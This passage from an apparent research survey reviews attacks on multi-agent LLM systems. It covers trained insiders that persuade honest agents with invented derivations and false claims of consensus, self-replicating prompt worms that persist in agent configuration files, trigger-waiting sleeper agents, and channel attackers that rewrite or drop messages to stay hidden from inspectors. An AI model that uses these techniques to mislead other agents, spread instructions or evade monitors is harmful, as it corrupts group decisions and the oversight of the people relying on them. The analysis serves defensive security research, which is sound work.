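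In the experiments, ReMA succeeded in 0% to 2% of untargeted attacks on each system, even when the attacker had all three pieces of information and tailored its answers to SecMAS. The defence still worked with three malicious agents out of ten, but it became vulnerable when the developer set f to 1 and two agents were malicious. Wang and colleagues suggest setting f to m/2 − 1, which is four for a group of ten, since higher values barely reduced the quality of the answers. This setting weakens the guarantee, however, because C² rises to 25.

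The tasks favour this defence because it needs an honest majority whose answers agree. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote each task and its solution, and the researchers kept only the tasks whose solutions Claude Opus 5 confirmed, so capable agents will probably agree on them. If the eight honest answers split five to three, two malicious agents could join the smaller side and make the sides equal. They would need to know which side was smaller, so reading might matter most on the disputed tasks that the experiment left out. If most honest agents make the same mistake, SecMAS will choose their wrong answer even without an attacker.

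### Insiders that learn how a group behaves

In open discussions, a malicious member can read the earlier rounds like everyone else. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much better an insider does when trained to use what it reads. Three honest agents and one insider start at random positions from 0 to 20 on a line, and the honest agents have ten rounds to gather at one position. In each round, every agent sees the others' current positions and previous messages, then sends a short message and chooses its next position. The insider isn't a rushing adversary, because it chooses its move without seeing the others' next moves.

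The honest agents run GPT-4o, with prompts that make them stubborn, suggestible or neutral. The researchers ran 50 games with each of the ten possible combinations of these personalities. They compared an insider given only a hostile prompt with one trained by trial and error on a small model of how the honest agents move. The trained insider chooses only a position, which the software inserts into a ready-made message.

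The honest agents reached consensus in 476 of 500 games without an attacker, 430 with the prompted insider and 417 with the trained one. The drop from 476 to 430 is about five standard errors, so the prompted insider clearly did harm. The drop from 430 to 417 is only about 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The trained insider also did better than the prompted one in only five of the ten combinations. These results don't establish Sun and colleagues' claim that training makes the attack more effective.

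Their comparison of two trained insiders is more informative about the effect of what an attacker can read. One insider knew the honest agents' personalities from the start, and the other had to infer them by watching a first game. A classifier identified every personality correctly from that game, and the honest agents then reached consensus in 420 of 500 games, almost the same as the 417 against the insider that already knew. In this game, the insider learned as much from watching the agents once as it would have from reading their instructions.

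A later study by an overlapping team found a much larger effect of training. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, used the same kind of game with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and ran 1,000 games for each insider. Their list includes an insider that reads nothing at all:

| Insider | What determines its position | Games that reached consensus |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.8% |
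| Random | Chance | 30.4% |
| Hostile prompt | The model's reading of the discussion | 32.4% |
| Extreme | The end of the line furthest from the honest agents' average | 24.4% |
| Trained to choose positions | A policy learned from simulated games | 23.2% |
| Trained to choose positions and write messages | A policy learned from simulated games | 14.0% |

The random insider did about half as much damage as the best one. The prompted insider did no better than the random one even though it could read the whole discussion, so access to the messages did little to help a model that hadn't learned how to use them.

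Comparing the random insider with the extreme one doesn't isolate the effect of reading, because the extreme insider can read the honest agents' positions and also always goes to an end of the line. An insider that declared 20 in every round would show how much going to an end achieves by itself. The results also varied a lot between the five batches of 200 games, and a gap of six points is only slightly larger than one standard error. The fully trained insider's lead over the others is harder to attribute to chance.

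Ju and colleagues then tested an insider in debates about difficult multiple-choice questions. Three honest agents and the insider first answered separately, then read one another's arguments and could revise their answers. The insider supported the same wrong option throughout and changed only its arguments.

To prepare, the attacker trains a language model on about 3,000 logged debates to imitate the honest agents. This "world model" predicts what each honest agent will write next from the discussion so far, and the insider practises persuasion against it. During a real debate, the insider drafts several arguments and sends the one that the world model predicts will work best, a step called planning.

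| Insider | Honest agents' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained, no planning | 61.0% |
| Untrained, with planning | 55.2% |
| Trained, no planning | 31.9% |
| Trained, with planning | 25.4% |

Most of the damage comes from training, which takes place before the debate. Planning lowers accuracy by only about six points, with or without training.

The world model is a close substitute for the honest agents. From the second round on, its answer matched the honest agent's in 82.7% of cases, compared with 84.7% for a second answer sampled from the honest agents' own model. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% when an agent was about to change its answer, but alternatives that predicted only the answer and not the message were correct in only about 45% of those cases.

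This kind of estimation can replace a view of the current round, since the insider can predict what the others are about to write. It doesn't replace a view of the earlier rounds, because the world model needs them as input. Ju and colleagues didn't test an insider that had to write all its arguments before the debate began. Such an insider might still do well. The trained insider learned to invent a derivation that leads to the wrong option and to assert that option confidently, and neither technique requires knowing what the others wrote. It also learned to claim that the group has already agreed, which is riskier for an insider that can't read the others' messages.

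In games with other layouts, the attack was strongest when the insider was connected to every honest agent and ineffective when it was connected to only one. These results don't isolate the effect of what the insider can read either, because an insider with fewer connections also has fewer agents to persuade.

The trained insider was hard to spot. A language model that read the transcripts correctly named the insider in 13.0% of debates, compared with 58.7% for P-RL, an earlier trained persuader. The model also accused somebody in 20.5% of debates with no insider, so acting on its accusations would be risky.

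Defences that filter messages helped only partly. Accuracy under attack was 32.3% with confidence-weighted voting, 36.8% with Self-Anchored Consensus, and 46.1% with W-MSR, a filter designed for numerical values. Retraining the honest agents raised it much further, to 68.8%. The researchers rewarded each agent for giving the same answer it had given without an attacker. The retrained agents also did slightly better than the originals when there was no attack. But the insider never trained against the retrained agents, and a defence-aware attacker might find new arguments that work.

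### Learning from replies or trying more often

Attackers that read an agent's replies usually also get more attempts, so it is hard to tell which advantage explains their success. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested this directly, but on single agents rather than groups. This report classes their attacker as multi-turn rather than adaptive, because it never chooses a new agent to take over.

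One language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model must keep a password secret. In another, it assesses a scientific paper, and the attacker can put false claims in the author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback on whether it succeeded. The defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Three models take turns as attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests.

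| Defender | Attack success in the first round | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In an earlier abstract, Jain and colleagues reported rates of 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. The rates differ between versions, but the pattern is the same.

Repetition alone, without any learning, could explain much of the increase. Gemini failed in three of its 315 first rounds. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 13% of contests, not far below the 16.8% observed in the experiment. The other two models had no first-round failures, but each attempt against them could still have had a small chance of success. If that chance were 0.6%, all 315 first rounds would pass without a success about 15% of the time, and fifteen attempts would still succeed at least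 once in about 9% of contests. These calculations probably overstate the effect of repetition, because some scenarios are much harder than others, and extra attempts add little where success is nearly impossible.

In a separate control experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its history with one that couldn't, and allowed both 15 attempts per contest. The attacker that could see its history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the other succeeded in none after 540 attempts. More attempts can't explain this difference, because both attackers had the same number.

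But the history contains both the defender's replies and the attacker's own past attempts. An attacker without it may do worse because it can't see the replies, or because it keeps sending much the same message. Testing an attacker that sees only its own past attempts would help separate these explanations. Without that test, the experiment shows that history helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from reading the replies. The result also covers only three scenarios.

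The researchers next tested whether a successful attack, once found, still needs live replies to work. They replayed the messages from 62 successful contests, unchanged, three times against each of the three defenders. Against the original defender, the messages worked in 125 of 186 trials, or 67%. The attacker had used replies to find these messages, but it usually didn't need new replies to reuse them.

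Some drop from 100% was likely, because the researchers replayed only successful contests, and some of those had succeeded by luck. The defenders also sample their words at random, so the same message can work once and fail the next time.

The same messages worked against the other two defenders in only 44 of 372 trials, or 12%. Even that average overstates how well messages transfer in most pairings, because 26 of the 44 successes came from the 36 trials in which messages that had beaten GPT-5.4 were tried on Gemini. All the other pairings together produced 18 successes in 336 trials. Most of what the attacker finds is therefore specific to its target.

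This is plausible because the defenders have different weaknesses. In a larger repeat of the password scenario, Opus gave away the secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in three. In the paper scenario, Gemini accepted forged claims in 26 of 60 contests, and Opus never did. In one contest, Opus refused to reveal the password when asked directly, then included it in an explanation of how to format a database address. An attacker that sees such a reply learns what kind of request to try on Opus, but this knowledge may be useless against Gemini.

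These results suggest that an attacker could prepare an attack on a panel of copies of one model without seeing any of the panel's discussion. It could buy access to the same model, collect replies until it found a message that worked, and then send that message to the panel. A panel of different models would probably be harder to attack this way. None of these experiments tested this attack on a group, and the members' instructions might matter as much as the model.

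The defender's lack of memory also helped the attacker. In another control on three scenarios, an attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each time and in 17 of 54 when it remembered the earlier rounds. With instructions written for a continuing conversation, the attacker succeeded in eight. Members of a panel that meets for several rounds remember what was said, so a malicious member whose first argument fails has to make its second to agents that have already seen the first.

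## Experiments in which malicious behaviour spreads or waits

In the experiments described so far, the malicious agents behaved maliciously from the first round, and their number never changed. An adaptive adversary takes control of more agents during the run. The closest equivalent in language-model experiments is a message that makes each agent that reads it pass it on, so every victim becomes an attacker. Other experiments keep the number of malicious agents fixed but have them behave well until a trigger appears.

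### How a message spreads

Suppose 100 agents pair up at random in every round and talk. One is compromised and carries a message containing an instruction to repeat it to others. When a compromised agent talks to an honest one, the honest one becomes compromised with probability p. If p is 0.5, there are 1.5 compromised agents on average after the first round and about 2.2 after the second. Growth slows only when compromised agents mostly meet one another.

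| Round | Compromised agents | Chance that they hold a majority on a random committee of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 22 | 7% |
| 10 | 42 | 35% |
| 13 | 78 | 93% |

These counts are approximate averages, and a real run may lag behind them because the first agent can fail to spread the message several times in a row. Halving p to 0.25 only delays the spread, and the count passes 20 in round 15 instead of round 8. The spread stops only if agents also recover. If each compromised agent returns to normal with probability q per round, the message dies out when q is at least p.

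### Two attacks from 2024

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that spreads through an image instead of text. Each agent ran LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both, and kept an album of recent images. In every round, half the agents picked an image from their album and sent it with a question to a partner, which answered and saved the image. The researchers altered one image slightly so that agents would always pick it and would then produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance. They tuned the alteration on 512 chat records from a run without an attack, then placed the image in one agent's album in a new group of 256 agents. By round 24, about 98% of the agents were producing the sentence.

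Only the agent asking the question can pass the image on, so a compromised agent has a chance to spread it in about half the rounds. Agents recover when newer images push the malicious one out of the album. If each chance to spread the image succeeds with probability β and agents recover with probability γ per round, the image dies out when β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise the share of compromised agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% for β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. Cutting the album from ten images to two slowed the spread but didn't stop it.

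The time needed for the image to spread grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. The paper's subtitle says that a single image can jailbreak a million agents. In the simulation, one image did so in fewer than 32 rounds, starting from copies in 1,024 albums to save computing time. By the researchers' formula, starting from one album would have added at least 14 rounds.

Text prompts did not spread in that experiment. Later the same year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) described a text prompt that spread among agents running GPT-4o. Starting from one compromised agent, it reached all ten agents after 4.7 turns on average and all twenty after 6.3. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of compromised agents can at most double each turn, so reaching ten takes at least four turns and reaching twenty takes at least five.

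The agents in this simulation recalled only three memories at a time, selected partly by the importance rating they had given each one. The text therefore also raised its own importance rating. Without the higher rating, agents soon stopped recalling the text, and the number of compromised agents fell to zero.

### Newer attacks and defences

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested CORBA, a fixed prompt that makes an agent keep repeating the prompt to itself and its neighbours instead of doing useful work. They compared it with a simpler prompt that told agents to repeat their last action and ask others to do the same. CORBA blocked more agents in every network layout tested. But when agents shared one chat history, the simpler prompt did better against GPT-3.5 in all six comparisons, so whether CORBA is the stronger attack depends on the model and the setting.

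The most detailed recent test is *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It targets OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that connect to chat services. Each agent loads a configuration file whenever it starts, and the attack works by getting the agent to write the attack's text into that file. A trial succeeded if the text stayed in the file and the agent, after restarting, carried out a planted command and then passed the attack on. Across 2,250 trials, the success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

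The attacking agent had up to three attempts per victim, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. On average, it succeeded at the first attempt in 46% of trials and within three attempts in 63%. Zhang and colleagues present this rise as evidence for persistent persuasion. However, three independent attempts at each model's first-attempt rate would have succeeded in over 80% of trials, so repetition alone could explain the rise. The attacker could see the victim's replies in every condition, so the experiment doesn't measure how much seeing them helped.

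Its results on longer chains suggest that a self-copying message spreads further if it stays the same. The researchers followed each chain for at most five hops from agent to agent. Attacks that pointed to a fixed web page travelled 4.1 hops on average, and those that used a fixed software package travelled 4.8. When each agent had to write the message out again, the average was 3.0, because retelling weakened the message. For example, an order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a peer.

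A fixed message can still lose its effect. *Agent Smith* reports some failed runs with less heavily altered images in which the image kept spreading but agents stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. Gu and colleagues think the conversations may have moved too far from the records used to tune the image.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that in a population of 40,000 agents that each meet five others per cycle, about 95% would end up compromised if operators cleaned 5% of compromised agents per cycle. Contrary to their conclusion, cleaning alone can contain the attack in their model, but operators would have to clean 67% of compromised agents per cycle when agents use the most resistant model and 81% when they use the least resistant. The calculation assumes that agents mix evenly, and the researchers expect slower spread in practice.

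Blocking shell commands stopped the planted commands, but the agent still passed the attack on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. Running the agent's tools in a disposable container stopped the attack in every trial, because the changes to the configuration file disappeared with the container.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, showed a worm spreading over three hops between different agent frameworks and proposed a defence. The defence marks everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text, then either stops the agent from rereading that material or blocks it from taking risky actions. They proved that if the software enforces these rules without exception, a message can't pass through a stored file and then cause a risky action. They tested the defence on one framework and reported no disruption to normal work, but gave no measurements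 of its overhead.

That drawback could be serious for a panel. Their definitions count sending a message to another agent as risky. If the panel treats its members' messages as untrusted, a reviewer that reads the others' verdicts in round 1 can't send a verdict in round 2 until something outside the model approves it.

### Following the network or choosing victims

None of these self-spreading attacks lets the attacker choose victims once the attack has begun. In the simulations with random pairs, the next agent to read the message is random. CORBA spreads to every neighbour, and AgentWorm spreads to any agent that shares a channel with a compromised one. Zha and Wang state that a compromised agent doesn't need to target any particular peer.

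Spreading therefore gives the attacker more agents, but the attacker cannot choose which ones. An attacker that has spread to 22 of 100 agents is no more likely to hold a majority on a random committee of five than a static adversary that controls 22. An adaptive adversary needs to take over only three agents, because it can choose ones that are on the committee.

Gu and colleagues also considered an attacker that directly compromises one agent per round. In 32 rounds, it could compromise at most 32 of the 256 agents, while the image reached almost all of them. But if a committee of five makes the decision, the slower attacker may be more dangerous, provided it can see who is on the committee and compromise them in time.

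An attacker can also write a message in advance that makes each agent's actions depend on its role. In *Prompt Infection*, an agent with database access collects records and an agent that can run code sends them out. An attacker could similarly instruct agents to change their vote only if they are on the committee. The attacker wouldn't need to know who the members were, but the message would have to reach enough of them before they voted.

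### Agents that wait

A sleeper agent behaves well until it meets a trigger, such as a certain kind of request. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against sleepers in teams of AI agents that write software. Before the run, the researchers chose some of the coding agents to inject harmful instructions or code when a trigger appeared. About one request in six contained a trigger.

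The defence works as follows:

1. A small model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another and lets clearly harmless ones through.
2. A jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise judges the rest. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score multiplied by its stated confidence.
3. The verdict changes the sender's trust score, and a harmful instruction counts for much more than a harmless one.
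4. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but an empty memory.

The trust score is a/(a + b), where a grows with good behaviour and b with bad. Suppose each good action adds 1 to a and each bad action adds 10 to b. An agent with five good actions falls below 0.3 after two bad ones, while an agent with fifty good actions takes twelve. A sleeper agent that waits can therefore build up trust, even when the penalty is ten times the reward.

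Across four frameworks and five models, DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks on average, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence called AgentShield. DynaTrust's lowest rate was 85.4%. A stricter system that isolated agents at the first failed check blocked 94.8%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 85.4% to 66.5%. The completion rate with DynaTrust was 84.9%.

Most of this protection comes from the screening and the jury, which still blocked about 80% of attacks without the changing trust scores. In a test of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the system isolated the sleeper only at turn 69. The jury could still block individual instructions before then, so not all the earlier attacks necessarily succeeded.

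The sleepers are a static adversary, because the researchers fixed their identities in advance and only their behaviour changes. A proof that a protocol tolerates f Byzantine agents already covers up to f sleepers, since it allows Byzantine agents to act honestly for any length of time. Systems that use past behaviour to estimate who is malicious can't identify sleepers before the trigger, because there is no malicious behaviour to observe.

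Reputation scores can help sleeper agents. Suppose three of the seven panel members are sleepers with perfect records and trust scores of 1.0 each, while the four honest members have made mistakes and score 0.7 each. The honest members would win a plain vote 4 to 3, but if votes were weighted by trust, the sleepers would win 3.0 to 2.8. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their jury needs mostly honest members and that a coordinated group could get past it.

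Replacing a sleeper agent with a copy helps only if the malicious behaviour came from its memory. If the behaviour comes from the model itself or from an untrusted supplier's software, the copy will have it too. Defences against sleepers are also hard to compare. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger. Li and colleagues had to build their own test by mixing two existing sets of tasks.

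### Position in the network

In experiments by El Mir and colleagues and by Ju and colleagues, attackers did the most harm from well-connected positions. An attacker that can choose its position might therefore prefer a well-connected one, but in both studies the researchers set the position before the run.

CORBA's tests compare whole networks instead of positions, because each trial started from a random agent. The ranges below cover four models.

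| Network | Share of agents blocked | Turns until the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Cycle | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Random | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 |

The layout clearly affected how many agents CORBA blocked, although *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes the attack as "topology-agnostic". For every model, CORBA spread fastest in the star layout, probably because a message that reaches the centre can then reach every other agent in one step.

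Starting at a central agent mainly lets a self-spreading message reach the others sooner. Suppose seven agents form a star, and each compromised agent converts each neighbour with probability 0.5 per round. After two rounds, an attack has compromised 5.5 agents on average if it started at the centre and 3 if it started at the edge. If agents never recover, both attacks eventually reach all seven. A position chosen in advance therefore matters most when the panel decides quickly or when compromised agents recover.

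### When f grows during a run

A guarantee for up to f Byzantine agents holds only while their number stays within f. Malicious behaviour that spreads can break this assumption by making more agents Byzantine. Waiting doesn't break it if f includes the sleepers from the start, and neither does placing the malicious agents in well-chosen positions.

In the example with 100 agents and p = 0.5, the one-third bound allows 33 Byzantine agents, and the average number of compromised agents passes 33 in round 10. A deterministic protocol that tolerates 33 needs 34 rounds in the worst case, and by then almost every agent would be compromised. A protocol that finished in five rounds would face about seven compromised agents. So it is reasonable to assume a fixed f only when the run is short compared with the time the message takes to spread.

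The layout can also keep a message from spreading. If reviewers send their verdicts only to a manager and never read one another's text, a compromised reviewer can't compromise the others directly. A manager that is a language model may still be at risk, but ordinary code that only counts votes doesn't follow instructions hidden in them.

None of these experiments lets an attacker choose its victims based on live traffic, so none fully tests an adaptive adversary. A full test could use the panel of seven and compare three attackers, each allowed to take over two agents after round 1. One would choose its victims after reading the live messages, another after reading a recording of a different run, and the third at random. If all three used the same takeover method and gave the agents the same instructions, any difference in success would come from the choice of victims.

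## Experiments with an attacker on the communication channel

An attacker can also mislead a group of agents without taking any over, by changing the messages they send each other. Cryptographers usually study this attacker with a model that Dolev and Yao proposed in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), in which the attacker receives every message. It can deliver the message, change it, hold it back, repeat it later, or send one of its own under somebody else's name. It can also take part as an ordinary user with its own keys. Its only limit is cryptography, because the model assumes that nobody can decrypt or forge anything without the right key.

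One of Dolev and Yao's examples shows that encryption alone may not keep a secret. Alice encrypts a message for Bob, writes her name on the outside and sends it. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same message for whoever is named on the outside and sending it back. An attacker that intercepts Alice's message can't read it, but it can replace her name with its own. Bob then encrypts the message for the attacker. If Alice puts her name inside the encrypted part, Bob will notice that the two names don't match.

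Unlike a channel attacker, a malicious participant can send messages only under its own name and can't interfere with messages between honest participants. On the panel of seven, two malicious reviewers control two verdicts, whereas a channel attacker that has taken over the seven links to the manager controls all seven, even though every reviewer is honest and f is zero.

If the attacker changes only messages to or from one of the seven reviewers, the other six see nothing that a Byzantine reviewer couldn't have caused. A protocol that tolerates one Byzantine agent therefore protects those six, but not the honest reviewer whose messages the attacker changes. If the attacker instead alters what reviewer 1 tells reviewer 2, what 3 tells 4, and what 5 tells 6, it would take at least three Byzantine reviewers to have the same effect, so a guarantee for two doesn't cover the attack.

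### Intercepting everything one agent hears

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, introduced Agent-in-the-Middle, or AiTM. The attacker controls the messages on their way to one agent, the victim, but can't touch the other agents or their links. It knows the group's task, but not how the agents are connected or which models they run. Each exchange goes as follows:

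1. The attacker intercepts the messages that other agents have sent to the victim.
2. Its own language model reads them, together with the instructions it gave the victim earlier, and judges how well those instructions have worked.
3. It writes new instructions and sends them to the victim.
4. The victim responds to them and passes its answer on to the other agents.

This attacker is static because the experimenters choose the victim beforehand. It is also rushing because it reads the messages in an exchange before sending its own. A victim that obeys the attacker becomes Byzantine, so the attacker uses the channel to corrupt an agent.

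He et al. tested the attack on groups of three to six GPT-4o agents, built with AutoGen and Camel and connected in one of four ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, agents discuss the task in pairs and report to a parent. In a complete network, every agent talks to every other, and in a random network, the software chooses the connections at random for each task. The attacker had one of three goals: to shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer by four places, so that A becomes E, to insert into a program a function that lists users' files, or to make the group refuse the task. The table gives the success rates with AutoGen.

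| Goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the answer's letter | 88–93% | 41–45% | 44–51% | 41–52% |
| Add a function to the program | 95–97% | 90–91% | 92–96% | 77–83% |
| Refuse the task | 86–96% | 74–94% | 87–95% | 66–89% |

With Camel, the rates ranged from 49% to 99%. Several numbers differ between the paper's tables. For example, the tree and complete results for one of the Camel tests are swapped, so small differences between layouts mean little.

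The high success rates for the chain are unsurprising, because only the first agent receives the question, the attacker controls every message the second agent receives, and the third receives messages only from the second. The success rate also depends on how odd the result looks to the other agents. An extra function doesn't stop a program from working, but "E" is a strange answer to a question with four options. Ordinary software that accepted only the letters A to D would have stopped every attack that succeeded in producing an "E".

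The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's place in the speaking order. In the complete network with AutoGen, the attacker shifted the letter in 44% of cases when it intercepted messages to the second speaker and in 95% when it intercepted messages to the third. The third speaker's messages contain more of the discussion, which gives the attacker more to read. Also, no agent speaks afterward to correct the third speaker, and the model that judges the discussion reads its answer last. The experiment didn't measure how much each of these advantages contributed.

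He and colleagues also tested two complete systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the victim's role. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when the victim was one of the two executive agents, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer. ChatDev prescribes what each phase may discuss and produce, so the executives cannot put code into the program.

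### Does Agent-in-the-Middle need to read?

He and colleagues never tested an attacker that couldn't read the intercepted messages. None of the attacker's three goals depends on what the honest agents say, since an order to refuse, or to shift whatever letter is correct, is the same for every question. Text that the attacker writes in advance also has a large effect. The researchers compared three versions of the attacking model's standing instructions, each more insistent and with stronger claims of authority and evidence than the last. In the complete network with AutoGen, the success rate for shifting the letter rose from 14% to 30% to 44%, while the attacker's access stayed the same.

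Being able to replace a message may not be enough by itself, though. If an attacker in a chain replaced every message with fixed text, the victim might never learn the question and so couldn't shift the letter of the right answer. The attacker could avoid this by adding its own text to the end of each message without reading or changing the original. A fair test would compare that attacker with one that reads the messages.

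The gain from a more capable attacking model is also uncertain. The paper reports 44% success in the complete network with GPT-3.5 as the attacker and 58% with GPT-4o. But its main results list GPT-4o as the attacker for the same test, with 44% success.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a study with the same first author, repeated the refusal attack on groups running Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The attack succeeded in 74% to 95% of cases. A filter that looks for suspicious patterns in how a language model attends to each message reduced the success rate to between 14% and 25%. The filter flagged 80% to 87% of the attacker's messages. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in runs that had no attack and ended in a correct answer.

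In another test, the system removed any agent if the filter had flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. The attack's success rate fell below 3%, and the paper reports that the system found every malicious agent. However, AiTM has no malicious agent, so the system removes an honest agent whose messages the attacker controls, and the attacker can then move to another link. An attacker that could forge sender names could also get agents of its choice removed by sending suspicious messages in their names.

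### Small edits over several rounds

A model that inspects the messages can often spot AiTM's instructions. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, presents MAST, which makes smaller changes to messages over several rounds. Its attacker controls some of the links between agents and watches the system over a long period.

The researchers first train a language model to plan such attacks:

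1. The model proposes several sub-goals for the next round, each with an agent to mislead and a way to do it.
2. A simulation of the group applies each sub-goal once, and GPT-4o estimates how much damage it did.
3. If two sub-goals tried from the same point differ enough in their estimated damage, training makes the model more likely to propose the better one.

Training took three rounds, each with about 20,000 such pairs from 600 tasks. During an attack, the model sets an overall goal for the task. In each round, it reads the intercepted messages and either picks a sub-goal or decides to change nothing. It then rewrites a message within two limits on how far the meaning can shift. Cosine similarity to the original must be at least 0.80 for the subject, verb and object, and above 0.92 for the whole message. If no rewrite meets both limits, the original goes through unchanged.

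In one physics question, the attacker altered quantities in the agents' reasoning for two rounds and did nothing in the third. By then the agents had already adopted the altered quantities, and they agreed on a wrong answer.

MAST comes closer to an adaptive adversary than the other attacks so far, because its attacker reads live messages and then picks whom to mislead during the run. But the attacker can choose only among links it already controls, so it counts as static if those links are fixed beforehand. No test fixes the target and keeps the rest of the attack the same, so it's unclear how much the choice of target helps.

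The preprint of *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* compares MAST with AiTM, Debate-Attack and AutoInject on six tasks, each in three layouts. In Debate-Attack, a malicious member argues for false claims, while AutoInject inserts errors into an agent's messages. A separate model, the inspector, checks every message for signs of tampering, and the stealth score reflects how well an attack avoids detection. The table shows simple averages over the 18 combinations of task and layout.

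| Attack | Success rate | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 83% | 74% |
| AiTM, refusal | 69% | 21% |
| AiTM, chosen behaviour | 67% | 36% |
| Debate-Attack | 39% | 55% |
| AutoInject | 26% | 68% |

The difference in stealth between MAST and AiTM is large, but their success rates aren't comparable. An attack counts as successful if the attacker's goal appears in the final output. MAST sets its own goal for each task, so it can choose an easy one, while AiTM has to pursue a fixed goal. The MAST researchers partly credit its results on complex tasks to this freedom. They also averaged AiTM's results over its three levels of persuasion, whereas He and colleagues used the strongest level by default.

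MAST also did worse against more capable agents. The main tests used agents running Llama 3.1-70B. When the agents ran GPT-4o instead and were arranged in a chain, the attack's success rate on exam questions fell from 82% to 64%, a larger drop than the "marginal" one the paper describes. MAST and AiTM both did poorly against the managed groups that Wang and colleagues tested.

The researchers removed parts of MAST one at a time, but never the attacker's view of the messages or the history:

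| Version | Success rate | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 75–90% | 71–79% |
| Without training | 32–36% | 48–56% |
| Without the limit on core meaning | 79–88% | 49–54% |
| Without the limit on overall similarity | 75–91% | 55–63% |

The limits barely affect the attack's success rate, but they make it much harder to detect. MAST has to read the messages to stay undetected, because it can't keep a rewrite close to an original it hasn't seen. It is an open question whether it also has to read them to succeed, since the untrained version could read everything and still failed about two-thirds of the time.

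### Tampering with a question

A simpler experiment does separate reading from the power to add text. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, altered factual questions on their way from a user to a single language model. They used 3,000 questions and seven models, and tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without interference. The attacker made one of three additions:

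| Addition | Must the attacker read the question? | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction to answer wrongly | No | 55.3% |
| A false statement about the subject of the question | Yes | 42.9% |
| A false statement taken from another question | No | 26.3% |

Matching the false statement to the question raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points, so for this kind of attack reading helps. Yet the fixed instruction did better than either statement on average. (Some of these errors probably have nothing to do with the attack, because a model that answers correctly once may get the same question wrong the next time. Asking the original questions again would have shown how many.)

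Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer only 15% of the time under the fixed instruction, but about 70% of the time when it saw a matched false statement. Both Mistral models and Phi-3.5-mini did worse with the matched false statements than under the fixed instruction. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini is unusually good at following instructions, including the attacker's.

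The fixed instruction has two drawbacks for an attacker. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer it produces, since getting a particular false answer requires knowing the question. It's also easier to detect. The researchers trained a classifier to detect attacks from the model's uncertainty about its own words. Given one attacked and one normal answer, the classifier would rank the attacked one as more suspicious about 95% of the time for the fixed instruction and 87% of the time for the matched statement. As with MAST, reading seems to help the attacker avoid detection.

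### What encryption and signatures remove

Standard cryptography removes most of the channel attacker's powers. Encryption hides the text of a message, and a digital signature lets the recipient check who wrote it and that nobody has changed it. A signature doesn't show that the message is new. If a reviewer signs only the word "safe", the attacker can store that message and deliver it again when the panel considers an update with a back door. Replay protection prevents this by having the signature also cover the sender, recipient, task and round, so the recipient can reject a message that belongs elsewhere or has already arrived.

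| Protection | Can the attacker read? | Rewrite? | Replay old messages? | Drop or delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signature on the text alone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signature on text, sender, recipient, task and round | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The same, with encryption | Only who writes, when and how much | No | No | Yes |

AiTM and MAST both need to rewrite messages, so either kind of signature would stop them on an ordinary network link if recipients reject unsigned messages. But cryptography cannot force an attacker to deliver messages, and attacks that drop messages are much more effective when the attacker can read them. Suppose that all seven reviewers are honest, four vote "safe" and three vote "unsafe", and the manager takes the majority of the verdicts that arrive. An attacker that can read the verdicts drops two "safe" ones, and "unsafe" wins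 by 3 to 2. An attacker that cannot read them and drops two at random succeeds only if both are "safe", which has a probability of 2/7.

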